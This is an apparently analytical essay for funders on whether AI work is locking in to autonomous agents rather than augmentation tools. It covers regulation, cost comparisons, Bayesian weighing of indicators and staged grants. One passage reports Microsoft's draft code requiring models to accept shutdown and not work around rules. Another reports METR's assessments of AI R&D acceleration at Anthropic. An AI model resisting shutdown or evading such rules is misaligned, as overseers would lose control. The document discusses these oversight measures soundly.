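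The framework's advice on training may matter more for lock-in. It recommends that employees maintain their "tradecraft and foundational skills", which they would need if their employer later gave up agents. But the framework is guidance, so a company that ignores this advice breaks no law. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that an update on May 20 added case studies and new recommendations on multi-agent systems, third-party agents and over-reliance on automation.

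| Text | Status in late 2026 | Defines agents separately? | Who answers for an agent's acts? | Must a human approve steps? | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, but main high-risk rules not yet in effect | No | Developers and deployers, each for their own duties | Rarely; people must be able to oversee high-risk systems | Full evaluation due by August 2029 under the Act as adopted |
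| US federal standards work | Voluntary, with identity work unfinished | Yes | Assigns no legal liability | No general requirement | No fixed date |
| California's AI liability law | Binding | No | Developers and users cannot blame the AI's autonomy | No | No fixed date |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Binding, with compliance due in January 2027 for existing users | No | The business using the technology | No, but genuine human review avoids the duties | No fixed date |
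| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Yes | The deploying organisation and its overseers | Recommended at important points | Continuous updates |

### One hiring product under different rules

A company that receives 10,000 job applications a year could use an agent that reads them, rejects most applicants and invites the rest to interview. Or it could use an augmentation tool that points out relevant experience and possible gaps while a recruiter reads each application and decides whom to interview.

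Under the EU Act, both products would probably be high-risk, because both evaluate candidates and are likely to involve profiling. California's rules on automated decisions would apply to the agent, but not to the tool if the recruiter actually reviewed the applications. Clicking "approve" on the agent's list would not be enough to avoid the rules.

Small changes in wording could alter the balance a great deal. Say a recruiter costs $60 an hour, a full review takes five minutes, and approving a decision with a click takes five seconds. The agent has 100 customers and the augmentation tool has five. With these invented figures, three possible rules would add the following costs:

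| Rule | Yearly cost per customer of the agent | Yearly cost per customer of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter must review every application before deciding | $50,000 | None |
| A person must approve every decision | About $800 | None |
| Each product must pass a yearly audit costing $50,000 | $500 | $10,000 |

A requirement for full review strongly favours the augmentation tool, whose users already do that review. The approval rule is worded similarly but hardly affects the choice between the two products. The audit applies equally to both but favours the agent, because its developer can spread the cost over more customers, which makes the audit a legal source of increasing returns.

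A foundation with $5 million could pay for 100 of these audits, enough to support 20 augmentation tools for five years. If each tool attracted 100 customers in that time, it would no longer be at a disadvantage. Otherwise, the foundation would have to keep paying for its audits or let it fail.

### Microsoft's rules for its own models

Companies also write rules that bind only themselves but can influence what their products do. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that Microsoft published a 37-page draft code on September 14, 2026, to guide model development from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work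 around the rules.

A Microsoft model that followed this code could still do a whole job alone, as long as it stopped when told to. Ranking control above autonomy limits what an agent may do against people's wishes, but it doesn't give people more of the work or the decisions. To favour augmentation tools, the code would need another rule. It could, for example, require models to leave certain choices to the user even when the user hadn't asked to make them, though some users would find this irritating.

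Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* also has limited reach. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, points out that it binds Microsoft's own models but not the other developers' models that Microsoft hosts. Microsoft can change the code without asking a legislature, and had not yet used the draft in training. But the code was open for public consultation, so an outsider could propose a rule on shared decisions by doing little more than writing it.

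### How long a legal definition lasts

A law usually outlasts several generations of software, but legislators can amend it. Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026) reports that on May 7, 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to change the AI Act, less than two years after its adoption. Some of the standards and guidance that companies needed in order to comply were unfinished. According to Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, the deadline for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and education moved from August 2026 to December 2027.

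The 16-month delay suggests the Act is less rigid than its status as law implies. But moving a date is easier than rewriting a definition that many other articles depend on, so the deal is weak evidence that legislators could quickly change what counts as an AI system.

The American terms have changed faster. Between February and October 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By October, NIST, NSA and CISA were also defining "super intelligence agents" instead of AI agents. A term that lasts eight months poses little risk to builders of augmentation tools unless it ends up in a purchasing rule or contract.

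### Rules that restrain agents and spread them

The number of laws that mention agents is a poor indicator of lock-in. It was already rising in 2026, when China's internet regulator issued rules for "intelligent agents", as Hogan Lovells noted in June. But legislators would probably write such rules whether they were responding to people's growing dependence on agents or were worried about agents and wanted to discourage them.

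A single rule can both restrict agents and encourage their use. A strict identity standard, for example, would make each agent more expensive to build and limit what it could access, but it might also reassure a hospital that had refused to use agents at all. NIST expects standards to encourage adoption in this way. If the standards worked, agents would become safer and more common, and hospitals might reorganise around them.

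The cost of compliance for each design is more informative. The teams that build the same product as an agent and as an augmentation tool could also record what each version would need to comply with a given law. A lawyer would have to check the results, because developers might misread their legal duties. Repeating the exercise after each amendment would show whether the difference in compliance costs between the two designs was shrinking or growing.

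### Wording that would close the window

Of the four tests for lock-in, law does worst on lifetime, so a threshold should take account of when legislators will next review a text. One reasonable rule would treat the law as having closed the window in a market if a binding text there did any of the following and no review was due within three years:

- It limited a whole class of work to products that act alone. An example would be "Agencies shall purchase only AI systems certified to complete the assigned task without human input."
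- It protected companies from liability for an agent's decisions but not for decisions that people make with an augmentation tool. This would be close to the opposite of California's liability law, and could make it risky to leave a person in charge.
- It added more than $50,000 to the cost of offering a typical augmentation tool, while agents for the same work could avoid the cost or spread it over many more customers. The limit is the same as for the extra cost of building such a tool.

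The EU and Singapore texts, the two California texts and NIST's announcement contain no wording of the first two kinds. Nobody has published the costs needed to check the third condition for the EU's high-risk rules. But those rules apply to agents too, and their main duties had not taken effect by late 2026. So by this test, the law had not made it too late to change how people work with AI, though the answer on costs could change once companies have to comply.

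The cheapest way to influence the result is probably to comment on the standards that are still unfinished. For perhaps $20,000, a foundation could pay a specialist to spend a month preparing comments for NIST or a European standards body. The comments could propose that every test of an agent include a version for products in which the user does the work. NIST received 600 responses on agent identity, so such a comment would compete with many others. Commenting would still cost much less than paying for audits after a standard had left out augmentation tools.

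## How a funder could combine the indicators into a decision

A funder loses little by commenting on a draft standard, even if the comment doesn't help. A grant of several million dollars is harder to justify, because the same money could do good elsewhere. By late 2026, neither infrastructure spending nor the law had met the conditions for a closed window. Nobody had published the figures needed to check training environments, workflow integration or tooling, so the evidence could support very different conclusions.

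### The case that it is too late

The best argument that it is already too late is that the trends behind the indicators reinforce one another. A developer that has ordered too much computing power has a reason to sell agents, which use more of it. It buys training environments that reward finished work, so its next model is better at working alone. Its customers then delegate more and hire fewer juniors, until few of their staff could do the work with an augmentation tool. Start-ups see no buyers for such tools and build agents instead. All of this could happen while each indicator stays below its threshold.

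The European AI & Society Fund's *Strategy 2026-2030* comes close to this view when it describes the direction of AI as "captured by a small number of tech giants". But the view depends on every step in the chain, and the first was missing in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic was short of computing power.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, go further and argue that society never had the option of choosing tools over agents, which they call a "false choice". Inventors often arrive at the same technology independently, as two did in 1886 with the modern process for smelting aluminium. Societies can restrain a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power, but not one that offers a unique advantage, such as nuclear weapons. They put full automation in the second group because tools still need a person to operate them. Someone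 has to be in the room to use a vacuum cleaner, while robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

If they are right, there is no lock-in to undo, since every path leads to agents. But their claim is about the long run, and they accept that AI will assist workers for a while. A funder might think it worth making that period longer or better. They also have a financial interest in agents, since their company, Mechanize, sells training environments for them, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

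### The case that there is still time

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago answers Mechanize point by point. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport, so knowing about a technology does not determine what people do with it. Renewable energy could not compete with fossil fuels at first, and became competitive because governments and investors paid for it in the meantime. Drago expects workers threatened by automation to want tools that keep them employable, but he thinks this demand will shrink if many of them lose their jobs first, so "now is the moment to intervene". He co-founded the company Workshop Labs, so he too has a business interest in the debate.

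Evidence from late 2026 gives this side some support. Most of Anthropic's business customers could leave at short notice, the automated share of Claude chats had fallen as well as risen, and chips, environments and protocols were all going out of date within years. But a customer who can easily leave a supplier may still find it hard to work without agents.

People also disagree about which paradigm is winning. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) calls for resisting convergence on chatbots, and its alternatives include systems that people don't operate through conversation. Chatbots would have been an odd target if the industry had clearly settled on agents by then.

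### Whether anyone can know in advance

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent debates about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes society, rather than about the technology itself. Their paper focuses on whether artificial general intelligence would transform society, but the dispute between Drago and Mechanize looks similar. Both sides discuss the Aztecs, but neither says what usage figure would change its mind.

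Economic Consulting Associates' *Quick-start guide to carbon lock-in assessments* explains how officials who can't be certain of lock-in in advance can still work out how likely a bad outcome has to be before they should avoid the risky path. In the guide's example, building coal plants instead of gas plants gains a country $1 billion a year if emissions turn out to cost nothing and loses it the same amount if they are expensive, so coal is the better choice only if the chance of expensive emissions is below 50%. A funder can do the same calculation for AI without first settling the dispute about the Aztecs.

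### From readings to a chance

Suppose a funder starts at even odds that the window is open and then looks at three indicators. Each gives a reading that is twice as likely if the window is closed, appearing in 60% of closed cases and 30% of open ones. It helps to imagine 2,000 industries, half of them with an open window, and to keep only those that show the same readings:

| Readings so far | Open | Closed | Chance that the window is open |
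|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| One | 300 | 600 | 33% |
| Two, independent | 90 | 360 | 20% |
| Three, independent | 27 | 216 | 11% |

The last two rows apply only if the indicators are independent, meaning that if the funder already knew whether the window was open, one reading would not help predict the next. If all three reflect a single cause, the second and third add no information and the chance stays at 33%.

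Suppose that paying for alternatives to autonomous agents is worth 4 units if the window for change is open and nothing if it is closed, while the best other grant is worth 1 unit in either case. The expected value of paying for alternatives is then 4 times the chance that the window is open, so the break-even chance is 25%. If the chance is 33%, the expected value is 1.33 units and the funder should pay for alternatives. If it is 11%, the expected value is 0.44 units and the funder should make the other grant.

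The decision therefore depends on how independent the indicators are. With these numbers, contesting is worthwhile only if the three readings together provide less evidence than about 1.6 independent readings would.

### How many indicators there really are

The indicators probably share causes. A much better model could lead developers to order more chips, labs to buy harder training tasks and companies to delegate more work, all in the same year. A funder who counted these as three separate signs of lock-in would be counting the same cause three times, even though a better model is not itself lock-in.

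The indicators also share sources. Anthropic supplied the prospectus, the main series on usage and the interviews about reorganisation, and it created the protocol behind the largest download counts. If its customers differ from other companies' customers, several indicators will be wrong in the same direction.

A funder can check whether the indicators provide separate information by looking for cases where one changes and another doesn't. Between late 2025 and mid-2026, downloads of the Model Context Protocol's software kits grew at least fourfold, while the automated share of Claude chats hardly changed. That suggests more than one cause, though neither number measures lock-in well. Comparing professions would be a better test. If accountants' employers had reorganised around agents but still had plenty of good augmentation tools to choose from, while nurses' employers had not reorganised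 but had few such tools, the two indicators would clearly be providing separate information.

The absence of a sign is also evidence. In the example, each sign is absent in 40% of closed cases and 70% of open ones, so its absence favours an open window by 7 to 4. If one sign appeared and two independent ones did not, the chance of an open window would be about 60%. But an indicator that nobody has measured should not change the odds.

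The payoffs deserve as much scrutiny as the indicator readings. If contesting lock-in while the window is still open were worth 10 units instead of 4, the break-even chance would be 10%, and even the pessimistic estimate of 11% would justify it. If Gans is right that nobody can tell in advance which designs will help workers, the value should be lower than 4. At 2 units, the break-even chance would be 50%, and neither estimate would be high enough.

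### What it is worth to find out

A funder who knew for certain whether lock-in could still be prevented would contest the shift to autonomous agents only when that could succeed. If the chance that it could succeed is 33%, the funder would get 4 units when it can and 1 unit when it can't. That averages about 2 units, or about 0.67 more than the 1.33 available without the knowledge.

No real trial is that reliable. Suppose one gives an encouraging result 80% of the time if the window is open and 20% of the time if it is closed. From 33%, an encouraging result raises the chance to 67% and a discouraging one lowers it to 11%, at which point the funder makes the other grant instead. For a funder with $5 million, the trial would be worth the following:

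| Chance that the window is open | Value without a trial | Value with a free trial | Most a trial should cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.33 units | 1.67 units | $1 million |
| 11% | 1.00 unit | 1.09 units | about $400,000 |

The last column assumes that money spent on the trial reduces the value of the later grant in proportion.

The optimistic and pessimistic funders disagree about what to do without a trial, but both should be willing to pay for a cheap one. Asking 100 people to replace agents with an augmentation tool for four weeks would cost about $267,000 in compensation to their employers. The pessimist could pay that and have about $140,000 left for the tool and the research. Having eight teams build the same product both ways would cost $480,000, which would make sense only for the optimist. A funder can therefore start testing whether it is too late to change before settling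 how independent the indicators are.

### Staged grants and stopping rules

A funder can apply this reasoning more than once by paying out a grant in stages. A foundation with $5 million might spend up to $400,000 on the trial, then $1 million helping the first 20 departments to switch, and commit the rest only if those departments keep using the tool. Before each stage, it would write down the result that would make it stop. For example, it could stop after the trial if switching typically cost more than the $50,000 it could offer each department.

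The funder should also put the date of the decision in writing. Otherwise it can follow every disappointing trial with another and never have to admit failure.

Some funders have good reasons not to pay in stages. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years and plans to pay them upfront where feasible so that grantees have resources early. A small organisation can't easily hire someone on money that may stop after six months. But the lowest tier, up to $150,000, is partly for contained pilots. A funder could pay for a pilot in full and treat any larger grant as a separate decision.

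The MacArthur Foundation has closed a programme after a review of this kind. Between 2014 and 2020 it awarded $100.8 million to reduce nuclear risks, aiming for a more stable international regime by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. It asked an outside evaluator, ORS Impact, whether there were still "windows of opportunity" to reach those goals in time. According to the foundation, the evaluation found progress on short-term outcomes and many credible policy ideas, but also a nuclear regime considerably weaker than in 2015 and no clear path to the longer-term goals.

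MacArthur Foundation's *Hard choices and inspiring creativity* explains that the foundation decided to end its nuclear grantmaking in 2023. A review that looked only at the grantees' work might have recommended continuing. Before leaving, the foundation spent roughly $30 million more over three years to strengthen the field. Even so, grantees told Inside Philanthropy in *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* that nuclear security faced the most acute difficulties of the fields MacArthur was leaving, because it had few other funders. The market for augmentation tools may be just as dependent on a few foundations, so a stopping rule should come with money for an orderly exit.

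*Funders Must Rethink How to Lead Through Tech-Inflected Uncertainty* (Shevin and Johnson, 2026) objects to this whole style of planning, arguing that fixed targets assume a stable world and that a funder who holds on to them will make bad decisions when the world changes. It recommends watching for softer signs instead, such as new alliances, small practices that spread by themselves, and new defaults or protocols. This is a fair warning against judging a grantee by a number chosen three years earlier, but a funder who watches only for soft signs can nearly always find an encouraging one. A reasonable compromise is to let the rule change at scheduled reviews, before the new results come in, and to record the reason.

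A foundation should not be the only judge of whether its threshold has been crossed, because a well-informed outsider can read the same written threshold differently. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, disagreed in part with how Anthropic had judged the risks of automating its own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

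### Philanthropic budgets and the industry's

Humanity AI is probably the best-known attempt by foundations to influence what AI is for. Ten foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar Network, pledged $500 million over five years. One of their aims, according to the MacArthur Foundation, is that AI should "enhance how people work, rather than replace them".

That averages $100 million a year, enough to cover a little over 12 hours of the payments Anthropic expected to make under its commitments in the year after September 2026. The full pledge is about 1/1,800 of the company's $900.9 billion in commitments.

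Work is also only one of five priorities, alongside democracy, education, culture and security. If each received an equal share, work would get about $20 million a year. According to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, the pooled fund's first round gave $8 million to 12 organisations and set aside $10 million for the open call. Most of the 12 do policy research, advocacy, journalism or public education, and none is described as building a tool for a particular job.

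The open call is not an obvious source of money for testing augmentation tools either. It excludes projects that are mainly research or mainly promote adoption of particular AI tools, and it accepts AI products only if the communities they serve help design them. A trial would have a better chance of funding if a union or professional association ran it.

AI developers' philanthropy may be larger than Humanity AI's. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) announced plans to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in areas that include health, jobs and AI resilience. That is at least ten times Humanity AI's yearly average, but the foundation is tied to a company that sells agents.

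The task is less hopeless than it looks from these totals, because foundations don't need to match what the industry spends on data centers. Augmentation tools can run in the same ones. The more relevant costs are building a tool, testing it and helping people switch to it. If building an augmentation tool instead of an agent costs an extra $50,000, $20 million a year would cover the difference for 400 tools. It is harder to tell whether anyone would use them.

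### Where a small sum could still count

A small funder might do better with a narrower target than the whole AI industry, because it can still be possible to change how people work with AI in some places after it is too late in others. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations, says no single organisation can redirect AI development, and that is surely true of the industry as a whole.

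A funder could focus on a single profession. Divided among all 161,000 American aircraft technicians, $5 million is $31 each, which is too little to buy everyone a tool but plenty for trials at several airlines and training materials based on the results. Professions with their own qualifications are especially promising because an examining body could require candidates to diagnose a fault without an agent, which would give employers a reason to maintain that skill.

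A benchmark could have wider influence for less money, because developers improve what benchmarks measure. Suppose a benchmark tests people and AI working together on 500 tasks, with ten people attempting each task. At 43 minutes a task, as in CentaurEval's programming sessions, and $50 an hour, wages would cost about $180,000 for one model and $900,000 for five. Developing the tasks would cost extra, and the money would be wasted if no leading lab cared about its score. A funder could reduce that risk by asking labs beforehand which results they would publish.

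A public buyer can contribute its own budget. A city might spend $3 million a year on AI software for its caseworkers. A foundation could spend perhaps $200,000 helping the city write and test a requirement that every product include a mode in which the caseworker makes the assessment and the AI comments on it. A vendor that built this mode for one city could sell it to others. Vendors might add a poor version just to qualify, so the city would have to test the products with its own caseworkers before buying.

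Narrow targets also make the decision less sensitive to the independence problem. Suppose one profession has a 60% chance of an open window, and success there would be worth 2 units instead of the 4 for a broad campaign. A campaign there is then worth 1.2 units, which is slightly less than a broad campaign with a 33% chance but far more than one with an 11% chance. It beats the other grant in either case.

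### How quickly a reading expires

These estimates all assume that the evidence will stay valid long enough to act on, but it may not if models are improving quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they were between March 2024 and October 2025.

The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

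Still, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A funder should therefore be wary of year-old evidence about what agents can't do.

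In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains how short the deadline could be. Growth in training compute is not speeding up, so doubling overall progress requires software progress to be perhaps two to three times as fast. Software progress depends on researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra thinks the required labour speedup may now be about ten times, because new ideas get harder to find. If this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A funder who believed that would expect to have months, at most, to influence how people work with AI.

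Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a reason to expect a longer deadline. They also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they argue that the speed of human and organisational change limits AI's effects on society more than capability does. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. In one of their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by leading agents.

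On this view, the deadline depends on how fast employers rewrite procedures and stop training juniors. At the pace McKinsey's surveys found, it would take about three more years for 80% of large organisations to be scaling agents, and smaller ones would take longer. Slow change is still a concern, because organisations that take years to reorganise around agents may need years to change back.

The two views call for different trials. Suppose an open window has a 10% chance of closing within six months if organisations set the pace, and a 40% chance if capabilities do. These percentages are invented. Funding the full campaign immediately, from a 33% chance that the window is open, is worth 1.33 units. Running a free trial first is worth the following:

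| What sets the pace | Six-month trial | One-month trial |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 1.56 units | 1.65 units |
| Capabilities | 1.24 units | 1.58 units |

If AI capabilities determine how soon lock-in happens, a six-month trial is worse than no trial, because the results too often arrive after lock-in. A one-month trial is still worthwhile if it is equally accurate, but it may not be, since a month is too short to learn whether people can regain a lost skill.

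A funder should also update some indicators more often than others. Any comparison of agents with augmentation tools needs repeating after a major new model, which may mean every few months, while a count of unfilled junior posts can stay useful for a year. Faster AI progress does not always shorten the time left to act, because better coding agents make augmentation tools cheaper to build and each new model gives companies an occasion to reconsider how they work.

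### Who gains from "now or never"

Nearly everyone who comments on how much time is left has something to gain from a particular answer. A Ford Foundation director calls this a "generational moment for philanthropy" in the foundation's announcement. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals about countries other than the United States and China, has a section headed "The window is closing". The European AI & Society Fund says both that a few companies have captured AI's direction and that "we must seize this moment". Urgency helps foundation staff defend their budgets and helps grantees win grants. Companies that sell agents benefit if people think resisting is pointless, and so do funders who would rather spend the money on something else.

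This makes the claims weak evidence, though they may still be true. If grantees would say the window is about to close in 95% of cases, whether or not it is, hearing it should leave the odds unchanged. A grantee that says it is too late deserves much more attention, because it is arguing against its own grant. If grantees said this in 10% of cases where the window had closed and 2% of cases where it was open, the statement would favour a closed window by five to one, which is stronger evidence than two independent indicators gave in the earlier example.

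A funder can also check past warnings. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) described large-scale autonomous systems as the dominant vision of AI before agents were in wide use. It may have been right about what developers wanted, but a funder who took the dominance of that vision as proof that it was too late would have given up five years too early. Anyone who says "now or never" should be able to name the date after which they would stop asking for money, and to say whether they have named one before.

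Funders can also make it easier for grantees to report bad news. A foundation could pay for a trial in full whatever the result, publish that result, and promise the team six months of funding if the trial shows that it is too late to change how people work with AI. For a team of five costing $60,000 a month, that promise would cost at most $360,000. The money would be well spent if it kept the foundation from putting another $4 million into a campaign its own grantees no longer believed in.
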